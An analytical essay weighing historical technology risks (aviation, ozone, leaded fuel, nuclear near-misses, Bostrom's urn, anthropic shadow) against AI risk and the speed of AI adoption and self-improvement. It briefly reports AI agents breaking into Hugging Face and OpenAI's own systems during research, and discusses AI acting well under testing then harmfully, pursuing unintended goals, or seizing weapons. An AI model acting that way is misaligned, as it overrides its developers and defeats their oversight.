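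O'Keefe also looked at the deadliest wars, because someone worried about extinction cares more about the worst case than the average. In the data that Tabarrok used, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, but several in each later century did. A reader objected that wars may not have become worse for the countries that fight them. The English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the population but hardly affected the world total, because the rest of the world wasn't involved. On this account, the main change is that more countries now fight at the same time. The correction is fair but not reassuring, because a war that involves everyone leaves nobody outside it to help the survivors recover.

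A graph of past deaths also can't include weapons that nobody built or used, such as the gigaton bombs Gwern mentioned. So Tabarrok's figures are good evidence that ordinary conflict between states doesn't become much deadlier on average when technology changes greatly, but poor evidence about the largest disaster a new technology makes possible.

### Aircraft, cars, ozone, lead and carbon

Individual technologies show more clearly how a balance arises, and how long it can take.

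Flying became safe largely because people studied crashes. In 1954, two de Havilland Comets, the first model of jet airliner, broke up in the air and killed 56 people. Investigators put a Comet's body in a tank of water, raised and lowered the pressure inside it thousands of times, and found that the metal cracked from fatigue. Designers of later aircraft could avoid the same mistake. A passenger's chance of dying on a commercial flight was about 1 in 350,000 from 1968 to 1977, and fell to about 1 in 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. Bad mistakes still happen. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, airlines kept flying the model until another one crashed five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people.

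Cars are a less impressive success. American road deaths fell from roughly 20 for every 100 million miles driven in the early 1920s to a little over one now. Better roads, driving tests and seat belts helped, but slowly. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and no American state made ordinary drivers wear one until 1984. Cars still kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. Most people think driving is worth it, so a technology can balance out and still kill many people every year.

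Each aircraft or car failure killed at most a few hundred people and left behind both wreckage to examine and frightened customers who could demand something better. The damage to the ozone layer was harder to notice. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production. Countries have since phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it covers. Scientists expect the layer to return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

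The phase-out of CFCs is probably the best example of people preventing a global danger before it became a catastrophe. It helped that few companies made CFCs and that they could develop substitutes, but there was also some luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry might have used bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine is far more destructive to ozone, atom for atom, so there might have been a catastrophic hole over the whole world in the 1970s, before anyone knew enough to explain it.

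Thomas Midgley, the engineer who led the development of CFCs, had earlier discovered that lead stops car engines from knocking. Companies began selling leaded gasoline in 1923. In 1924 five workers who handled the additive at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning, and the next year public health experts warned that exhaust fumes might slowly poison the public. Manufacturers replied that nobody had proved this. The United States didn't begin a serious phase-out until the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021. For almost a century, lead from exhaust damaged children's brains and adults' hearts. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that ending the use of leaded gasoline prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

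Leaded gasoline can count as a success for the equilibrium view, since people did get rid of it. But the delay can't be blamed on ignorance or a lack of alternatives, because people had an early warning and other ways to stop engine knock already existed. The companies could easily see their profits, while parents couldn't tell which of a child's difficulties came from lead.

Fossil fuels have not balanced out yet. They made much of modern prosperity possible. In 1896, the chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that the carbon dioxide from burning them would warm the planet. Countries adopted a climate treaty in 1992, but yearly emissions from fossil fuels are now over 60 percent higher than in 1990. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialization to more than 420. Cheap solar panels and batteries may eventually stop the rise, but much of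 the warming will last for centuries. Each country benefits from the fuel it burns but shares the damage with all the others, so fear of the harm has produced only a partial response.

After the first clear warning, the main remedy took 13 years for ozone and 97 for lead, and carbon still doesn't have one after 130 years. These cases weren't picked at random, so they don't give a reliable success rate. The rate would depend on whether the list included successes like vaccines and refrigerators or failures like asbestos and cigarettes. None of these technologies could have killed everyone before people had time to respond. Nuclear weapons are the closest historical test of that danger.

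### Nuclear weapons

In some ways the nuclear record is better than people once feared. In 1963, President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and no terrorist group is known to have obtained one. Bostrom and van der Merwe's *How vulnerable is the world?* reports that the two superpowers held more than 60,000 warheads in 1986. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports a world total of about 12,187 in January 2026. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945.

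Treaties explain part of this, and deterrence explains much of the rest. Bostrom and van der Merwe note that by the mid-1960s each superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still strike back, which reduced the temptation to strike first. Unlike a seat belt or a repaired airliner, deterrence keeps people safe only while leaders remain afraid of one another and never misread a warning, because no country can stop a large nuclear attack.

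Nuclear powers have come close to mistaking other signals for an attack. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) describes four Soviet submarines that reached the Atlantic during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, authorized to launch a nuclear attack without asking Moscow. American ships dropped practice depth charges to force one of them to the surface. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and an officer named Vasili Arkhipov persuaded him not to. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

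In *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), Lewis, Williams and colleagues argue that nuclear close calls undermine the usual story of successful deterrence. There have been at least 13 since 1962, according to the University of Bristol's *Report reveals 13 'disturbing' nuclear near-misses*. Bennett counts 12 cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons or might have considered it, plus 13 close calls with accidental or unauthorized explosions. The danger did not end with the Cold War. In May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, although SIPRI reports that both sides then took steps to avoid escalation.

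Nuclear arms treaties are getting weaker. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. It expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two countries without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. President Trump wants any new treaty to include China, but China refuses to limit its arsenal, which SIPRI estimates at about 620 warheads and calls the fastest-growing in the world. In May, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of these weapons, failed for the third review conference in a row to agree on a final document.

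The number of warheads available for use has already begun to rise. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that it grew by roughly 130 in the year to January 2026, to about 9,745. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert.

Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and reaffirmed that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war, according to *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). They also promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but *'No winners in nuclear war'* (Hilotin, 2026) reports no deadline, format or new treaty. Such a promise is better than a threat, but it doesn't replace limits and inspections.

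It is hard to say whether nuclear weapons have done more good than harm. They may have prevented another world war, which would have killed tens of millions of people. But if the chance of a nuclear war is 1 percent a year and such a war would kill a billion people, the average toll is 10 million deaths a year, which would equal the death toll of the Second World War about every seven years. Even if nuclear weapons have saved lives so far, they could still end up killing far more people than they saved.

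### What do 81 years without nuclear war prove?

The last nuclear attack was 81 years ago, and this puts some limit on how dangerous the world can have been. If the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, and we call it *p*, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years is (1 − *p*)<sup>81</sup>. Statisticians often reject an assumption that would make the observed result less than 5 percent likely. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives

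*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/81</sup> ≈ 0.036.

At 95 percent confidence, the record is compatible with a risk of up to about 3.6 percent a year. Any higher risk would have made such a long peace quite surprising. The figure is not an estimate of the risk, and it doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the risk is lower.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of avoiding one for 81 years | Chance of avoiding one for the next 100 years |
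|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 90% |
| 1% | 44% | 37% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 0.003% |

The long peace is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10 percent. But it is only about twice as likely with a yearly risk of 0.1 percent as with 1 percent, so it does little to help us choose between those two figures, even though the difference between them matters a great deal over the next century.

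Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who has also written about nuclear risk, compared 66 years without nuclear war to a coin coming up tails 66 times in a row. He thought we could learn little from this streak about the chance of heads, which stands for nuclear war. He wanted to use more of the evidence, including near misses.

The close calls can change the estimate considerably, depending on how dangerous each one was. If there have been 13 since 1962 and each had a 5 percent chance of becoming a nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them was 51 percent (0.95<sup>13</sup>), and the average risk was about 1 percent a year. If each had only a 1 percent chance, the average risk was about 0.2 percent a year. Carl Lundgren considered wars that start from a crisis, a false alarm or conventional fighting, and concluded that the expected probability of nuclear war over 66 years had been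 above 50 percent. That is equivalent to a steady risk of just over 1 percent a year.

An optimist can read the same incidents differently. Petrov's job existed so that a person would check the computer, and the check worked. In a close call, something goes wrong and something else stops it, so the incident is evidence of both. Nobody can rerun September 1983 with other officers on duty to see how often they would have made the same decision, so any estimate of the odds of disaster depends on judgment.

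All these estimates are averages over a period in which the danger changed. The risk was probably higher during the Cuban missile crisis than in the 1990s. The world has gone 81 years without nuclear war, but arms-control treaties were in place for most of that time, so the record doesn't prove that the next 20 years will be as safe without treaties.

The record for AI is much shorter. People have used modern chatbots widely for about four years. By the same formula, four years without a catastrophe is consistent with a yearly risk of up to 53 percent. Other things we know about chatbots make a risk that high implausible, but their record so far adds very little evidence of safety. The pessimists also fear much stronger systems, which have no record yet.

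### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to pulling balls out of a large urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People haven't pulled out a black ball yet, but Bostrom thinks this is because of luck rather than wisdom.

Bostrom's main example starts in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of metal, two sheets of glass and a battery had been enough. Szilard couldn't have warned other physicists without spreading the secret, and some of them would have discovered it anyway. After a few cities were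 destroyed, governments might have banned glass and batteries and searched people's homes for them. Civilization might not have survived, and the only difference from real history would have been a fact of physics that nobody chose.

Bostrom's hypothesis that the urn contains at least one black ball means that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing and cooperation. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. He considers the world vulnerable because governments can't reliably stop every dangerous individual, countries can't reliably solve problems together, and among billions of people there are always a few who would destroy civilization even if doing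 so badly hurt them too.

Besides weapons that anyone can make, Bostrom and van der Merwe's examples of black balls include a weapon that lets a country destroy its enemy before the enemy can retaliate. Even if two countries both wanted peace, each might attack out of fear that the other would attack first. In another example, the climate is so sensitive that millions of people cause a disaster just by driving and using electricity, because their emissions warm the planet by 20 degrees Celsius.

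The urn is a good answer to the argument that we will survive the next invention because we have survived every one so far. Suppose people have drawn 300 important inventions and none was black. By the same statistics as before, up to about 1 percent of the balls could still be black. If 1 percent were, the next 100 draws would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one black ball.

But inventions aren't drawn at random. They tend to become more powerful, which makes later draws more dangerous. Some inventions can also protect us from others. An engineered germ would do less harm in a world that already filtered its indoor air, so the color of a ball can depend on earlier draws. Bostrom allows for this when he writes that a period of vulnerability can end once protective technology becomes affordable.

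He also writes that we can invent but can't "un-invent". This is true of knowledge, but people can sometimes stop using it. Chemists still know how to make CFCs, but the world makes almost none. A ban can work when production needs factories that inspectors can find, but it would work much less well for a weapon made from a battery and some glass.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether a black ball exists, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that there isn't one. That seems right, and it is enough to defeat a simple appeal to history. But it doesn't show how likely a black ball is, or give any particular reason to think that AI is one.

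### Can survivors trust their own history?

Another objection to learning from survival is that people can find evidence of plane crashes and past wars, but never of humanity's extinction. They would see a history without extinction whether the danger had been small or they had been lucky. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) concludes that observers systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen, because they cannot see the histories that nobody survived.

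Their argument has a simple mathematical basis. Let *P* be the chance of a catastrophe in a given period, and *Q* the chance that people survive it. If we look only at periods that people survived, the share that contain a catastrophe is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

Suppose supervolcanoes erupt in half of all periods (*P* = 0.5) and people survive one eruption in ten (*Q* = 0.1). The formula gives 0.05 / 0.55, or 1/11, so survivors would typically see an eruption in about 9 percent of past periods, although the true risk was 50 percent. This seems to imply that people who see a calm past should assume the real risk is several times higher than the frequency they observe.

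In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that this is a mistake. The calculation is correct, but it leaves out how unlikely people are to survive in such a dangerous world, so their survival is also evidence against the world being that dangerous.

For example, suppose the risk per period is either 50 percent or 9 percent, and people have lasted 11 periods and found one eruption. Among survivors, this history is about four times as likely if the risk is 50 percent. But people are about 280 times as likely to survive 11 periods if the risk is 9 percent. Together, these facts favor the lower risk by about 70 to 1. The two effects cancel out, so the best estimate of the risk is the frequency that people observe, one in 11.

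Thomas adds a thought experiment about a Martian who studies Earth's history and whose own life was never in danger. She can estimate the risk of eruptions in the ordinary way, as she would estimate a coin's bias by counting heads. A human scientist with the same records knows everything she knows. He also knows that he is the human, but he learns nothing new about volcanoes from that.

The older view draws on examples such as fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. If you catch only large fish, you can't conclude that the pond has no small ones. Thomas points out that this reasoning holds because the size of the holes normally has nothing to do with the fish. If somebody had designed the net to catch everything in that pond, the large holes would be good evidence that there are no small fish. Our existence is similarly informative, because we are less likely to be here if the world is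 dangerous.

The reply has persuaded many people who took the anthropic shadow seriously. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Rose (2024) opened an online discussion of the paper, where Lukas Finnveden looked for exceptions. He found that some of the shadow might return if there are many inhabited planets and we make unusual assumptions about which observers to compare ourselves with, but he didn't think any significant effect was real.

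Humanity's long survival is useful evidence about natural dangers. In work that Thomas discusses, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used our species' age of about 200,000 years to estimate the yearly risk of natural extinction. Surviving that long would be about a million times more likely if the yearly risk were 1 in 100 million than if it were 1 in 14,000. Optimists can use this to argue that nature is not about to wipe us out. The argument doesn't extend to recent inventions, because nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years and superintelligence doesn't exist yet.

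### Is AI like electricity, a bomb or a new species?

What we can predict about AI from history depends on which earlier technology we compare it with. If AI is like electricity, the outlook is good. Early electrical systems killed people with shocks and fires, and engineers, insurers and city governments responded with insulation, fuses and wiring rules. Like AI, electricity has uses in nearly every industry, and a society that banned it would have given up a great deal. But nobody thinks electricity could have exterminated humanity. Engineers can also test wiring and trust the result because a wire has no goals, whereas an AI system might behave well during a test in order to do something harmful afterward.

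Nuclear weapons are a better comparison for deliberate misuse and for rivalry between countries. Their history suggests that governments can avoid disaster for decades, but that the danger never goes away. AI would be harder to control in one respect, because anyone with a copy of a finished model can make another, which isn't possible with plutonium. In another respect it might be easier to live with. A bomb can't protect a city from other bombs, but AI can help with defense by finding software flaws and helping to design vaccines.

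The most frightening comparison is with the arrival of a more capable species. Bostrom knows of no civilization destroyed by its own inventions, but he gives examples of peoples destroyed by inventions from elsewhere, which a history of technology covering only the winners would omit. European ships and weapons were close to a black ball for the indigenous populations of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The better technology of *Homo sapiens* probably also helped drive the Neanderthals and Denisovans extinct.

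A commenter on O'Keefe's essay thought that conflicts between humans and animals would teach us more than wars between humans, because a human conqueror usually wants the land to remain fit for humans. American bison fell from tens of millions to a few hundred in the wild during the 19th century, partly because people wanted their hides and their land. Rats have done very well around people, even though people have tried much harder to kill them. A species can survive a more capable one if it can live on what the other leaves behind. O'Keefe accepted that conflict between humans and animals might be the better model in extreme cases, but said it would still matter whether people could keep control of their nuclear weapons if an AI tried to seize them.

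The bison comparison is also weak in an obvious way, because companies design AI, train it and decide which versions to keep, while bison did none of this with humans. So AI's goals need not be as indifferent to us as ours were to bison. The comparison holds only if training fails to produce the intended goals and AI becomes too strong for people to correct. Optimists and pessimists disagree about both. Calling AI a new species or a tool therefore doesn't show whether it is dangerous.

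A forecast can combine several comparisons. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AI will turn out like electricity, with no risk of catastrophe, and a 15 percent chance that it will turn out like nuclear weapons, with a 10 percent risk this century. They see a 5 percent chance that it will turn out like a new species, with a 50 percent risk. The total risk is 0 + 1.5 + 2.5, or 4 percent, and more than half of it comes from the comparison they consider least likely. They should give that comparison more weight if AI systems increasingly pursue goals that nobody gave them, and less if the systems keep doing what people ask as they become more capable.

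## Will society have time to adapt to AI?

After the first clear warnings, people took 13 years to act to protect the ozone layer and 97 to get rid of leaded gasoline. Societies survived those delays because both dangers grew fairly slowly. Whether AI follows the same pattern depends partly on how fast its dangers grow and partly on the adaptation lag, the time between when a new danger appears and when an adequate defense arrives. Societies can probably handle AI much as they handled electricity or cars if it changes the world over several decades, but the history of those technologies is a poor guide if the change takes only a few years.

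### Why change might take decades

The best-known argument that change will be slow is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that Thompson summarized. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to be comparably important. But they think its large effects on the economy and society will take decades to arrive, even if AI keeps improving quickly.

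They reach this conclusion by separating steps that people often lump together. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn the method into applications. People and organizations then adopt the applications, and the technology spreads into ordinary use, a process known as diffusion. Different things limit the speed of each step. A model that reads X-rays well might exist this year, but a hospital can't use it until somebody builds a product that works with its records. Doctors then have to learn when to trust it, and insurers and regulators have to decide who pays and who is liable for mistakes.

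Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI most where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. The essay also describes a program from the medical software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms.

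AI also has to learn some things by doing them. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, since losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved in a similar way, because better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But this took more than two decades, since a driving mistake can kill someone. Testing a drug or an economic policy also means experimenting on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers do much more of this kind of experimenting.

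Organizations may adapt even more slowly. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. According to the slides, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

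In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their case in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, writing that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when companies develop it. Even if a laboratory invented a far better model tomorrow, society would therefore still have years to decide how to use it. For the same reason, they said, neither a laboratory breakthrough nor a disappointing new model should change anyone's opinion of their view.

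The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face counts against the view that slow adoption will give society time to adapt, because OpenAI's agents did the harm during the company's own research rather than while customers were using them as a product. An AI that can act on its own is in use as soon as its developer experiments with it. Careful hospitals and slow regulators could not have prevented the break-in, because the agents didn't need their approval.

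### Why change might take only a few years

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the *AI 2027* scenario as the most detailed published account of how AI might change everything within a few years.

The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital has to hold meetings, spend millions of dollars and train its staff to install a sepsis detector, but a doctor who wants a chatbot's advice only needs a phone. The AI Futures Project cites one study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Companies can be bold too. In 2025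 the social network X released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler". X took Grok down only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied that diffusion depends on how much people use AI and what they use it for, not just on whether it has been deployed. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

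Both sides could be right, because AI's benefits might arrive at the speed Narayanan and Kapoor expect while some of its dangers arrive much sooner. Economic growth depends on what most organizations do, so a few enthusiasts won't raise it much. But one reckless user may be enough to cause a disaster. If one army in 20 lets an AI decide when to launch missiles, people are still at risk from that army even if the other 19 are cautious.

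The AI Futures Project thinks the most important early adopters will be the AI laboratories, the government and the military. Laboratories face little regulation and their staff are very good at using AI, so little stops them from using a new model immediately. In a survey of government employees, 51 percent used AI daily or several times a week. In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay because much of it is secret and it needs separate analysis. This is a large omission, since fear of an enemy is one of the most likely reasons for a government to abandon caution.

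The reply also questions whether AI must learn slowly. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so nothing about driving requires 20 years. AI has needed far more examples than people do, but future AI might need fewer. One reader, who had taught adults to ride motorcycles, doubted the comparison. Students lean and steer correctly without instruction, so perhaps evolution gave them most of the skill. In that case, their quick progress wouldn't show how much practice a machine would need.

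The deepest disagreement is about recursive self-improvement. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected it to begin within two to ten years and to produce AI so capable that present limits would no longer matter. Such an AI could, for instance, influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI would more likely take over research gradually than in one sudden leap. The AI Futures Project answered that it doesn't expect a sudden leap either, but that smooth growth can still be extremely fast.

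Narayanan and Kapoor don't think recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. They think many of the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. But they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. So the state of AI research is some of the best evidence about how much time society has to adapt.

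### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) describes how the company's researchers use AI agents. It estimates how often the agents finish a task without human help, and groups the tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

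Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

These are big improvements in seven months, but a success rate can't keep doubling because it can't exceed 100 percent. The researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so if they have learned what agents are good at, the rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. According to OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (September 2026), a person had stepped in to help at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

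*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on the November report, says that OpenAI's staff still mainly credited people with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But some who work on the first stage of training had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One still felt they were better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

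AI has done much worse at research when nobody can easily check the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' versions and firmly rejected both.

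AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the two agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never really changed course afterward. When they reviewed their own drafts, they noticed many of the problems that the experts later raised, but added caveats instead of doing better experiments. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

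Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their known views could have influenced the study. One reader suggested that some of the failures, such as poor use of time and money, might come from the software that directs the agent rather than the underlying model. If so, better software could fix them fairly soon. The trials are decent evidence that AI couldn't replace researchers in mid-2026, but weak evidence about 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

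Even a small amount of work that AI can't do could hold research back. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. This formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to find out how much a faster part speeds up a whole machine. Suppose AI makes its share of the work 100 times faster. If that share is half, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. If it is 80 percent, research goes nearly five times as fast, and if it is 99 percent, 50 times. Kapoor and Narayanan use the law to explain why AI progress may not explode. But it also means that most of the acceleration comes at the end, when AI takes over the last difficult tasks. A modest speedup today is therefore compatible with a very large one later.

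The speedup so far looks modest. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates that the best models have improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian article reports that on OpenAI's internal version of the index, they have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17 percent faster. Meanwhile, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), each OpenAI researcher used 5.7 working days of agent time per day in October, 11 times as much as in May.

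The comparison is rough, because the two versions of the index may differ, and models that benefited from all this extra work may not be out yet. But OpenAI also expects overall progress to grow more slowly than the amount of code its researchers write or the number of experiments they run. Extra code doesn't help a researcher who has to wait for computers to test it on. For now, AI research resembles a factory that has electricity but hasn't yet rearranged its floor to make use of it, though AI laboratories are trying to make the equivalent change within two years.

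### What a fixed delay costs

Suppose a danger doubles every *d* months, and defenses are always good enough for the danger as it was *L* months ago. During those *L* months the danger doubled *L*/*d* times, so it is now

2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup>

times as large as the defenses can handle. For example, imagine a security team that can stop as many attacks per week as there were a year ago, which was 1,000. If attacks double every 12 months, the team now faces 2,000 a week. If they double every four months, it faces 8,000.

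| The danger doubles every | Gap if defense is 12 months behind | Gap if defense is 4 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 2 times |
| 2 months | 64 times | 4 times |

A delay that is tolerable when a technology develops slowly can be disastrous when it develops quickly. If the danger grows three times as fast, defenders have to respond three times as fast to keep the gap from widening.

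This calculation favors the defenders, because it assumes that their defenses grow as fast as the danger and merely arrive later. If the two start equal, but the danger doubles every six months and the defenses double every year, the danger will be 32 times as large as the defenses after five years.

Recursive self-improvement would keep shortening the doubling time. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the last. Five doublings then take about 37 months instead of 60. In theory, all later doublings, however many there are, fit into the next 11 months. A shortage of chips, electricity or data would stop the growth at some point, but defenses that improve at a steady pace might be far behind by then.

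Nobody has measured either number for AI in general, and they probably differ a lot between fields such as computer security and biology. A model that scores twice as well on a test also doesn't necessarily do twice as much harm.

### Foxes and rabbits

Tabarrok's comparison with peak oil shows why people would want to buy a defense, but not whether they could get it in time. A commenter on his post, *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance*, agreed that defenders usually restore the balance if they have the resources and time, but argued that contests between rivals can also end with one side in complete control.

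In a type of AI called a generative adversarial network, for example, two programs train against each other, typically with one making fake images and the other trying to spot them. Both keep improving as long as they are evenly matched, but if one gets too far ahead, the other can't recover.

The commenter's other example is foxes and rabbits. Foxes don't normally eat every rabbit, because when rabbits become scarce, foxes starve or have fewer young, and the rabbits recover. Over many generations, rabbits evolve to escape better and foxes evolve to hunt better, so neither gains a lasting advantage. But if one side gains a large advantage before the other can adapt, it can wipe the other out, as people did with the dodo and the passenger pigeon. The commenter expects AI to change things that fast, and fears that it could help a small group make a biological weapon before anyone could develop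 a defense.

Another commenter objected that predators rarely drive their prey to extinction, so nature is stable overall even though populations fluctuate. The simplest predator-prey equations support this: the two populations rise and fall forever without either reaching zero. The first commenter replied that real habitats are usually large and complicated, which gives prey places to hide. In a sealed jar with plants and insects, species die out all the time.

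The modern world is like the jar in some ways. Billions of people use the same few operating systems, and an airliner can carry a virus to another continent in a day. But the foxes spare the last rabbits only because they run out of food. A blackmailer similarly needs victims who can still pay, while a terrorist or a hostile AI might not need its victims at all. On the other hand, people, unlike rabbits, can see a danger coming and prepare for it. The comparison is a good argument that speed can destroy a balance, but it doesn't show whether AI will be fast enough to do so.

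### Attackers don't have to wait

The limits on how fast AI is adopted described in *AI as Normal Technology* apply mostly to organizations that worry about accidents, lawsuits and regulators. Criminals don't need anyone's approval to use a new AI model, and many can tolerate failing nine times out of ten. They also don't have to redesign a factory or retrain a hospital's staff.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this point. They write that training a model to refuse harmful requests can deter casual attackers but won't stop determined ones, who can get what they want through harmless-looking requests. They conclude that people should block attacks where they arrive. Against fake emails, for example, they recommend spam filters, safer browsers and operating systems, and training for employees. But most of those defenses depend on organizations, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say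 are slow to change. An office that takes three years to adopt an AI assistant may take just as long to adopt an AI security system, so slow diffusion can delay defenders without slowing attackers.

By November 2026 their emphasis had changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They now take recursive self-improvement seriously and plan to measure it, though the 2025 essay hardly mentioned it. They still think people and organizations will set the pace of change, but they criticize those who treat existing institutions as fixed, and they want serious reforms. For instance, clinical trials will still take years even if AI discovers drugs faster, so they ask how to speed up drug testing. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so attackers will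 have them too.

This position is easier to defend than the original, but less reassuring. In 2025, the slowness of institutions was mainly a reason to expect enough time to adapt. Now it is also a problem to fix, and if institutions have to change quickly to keep up with AI, the argument no longer guarantees that they will.

People could also gain time by slowing AI down. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, called for voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety rules on the same September weekend that the company released its first figures on how AI is speeding up its research. The company had just shown that it could stop quickly. On July 20, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research systems, it shut down a service used for training, and it paused some training of its newest models for two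 weeks.

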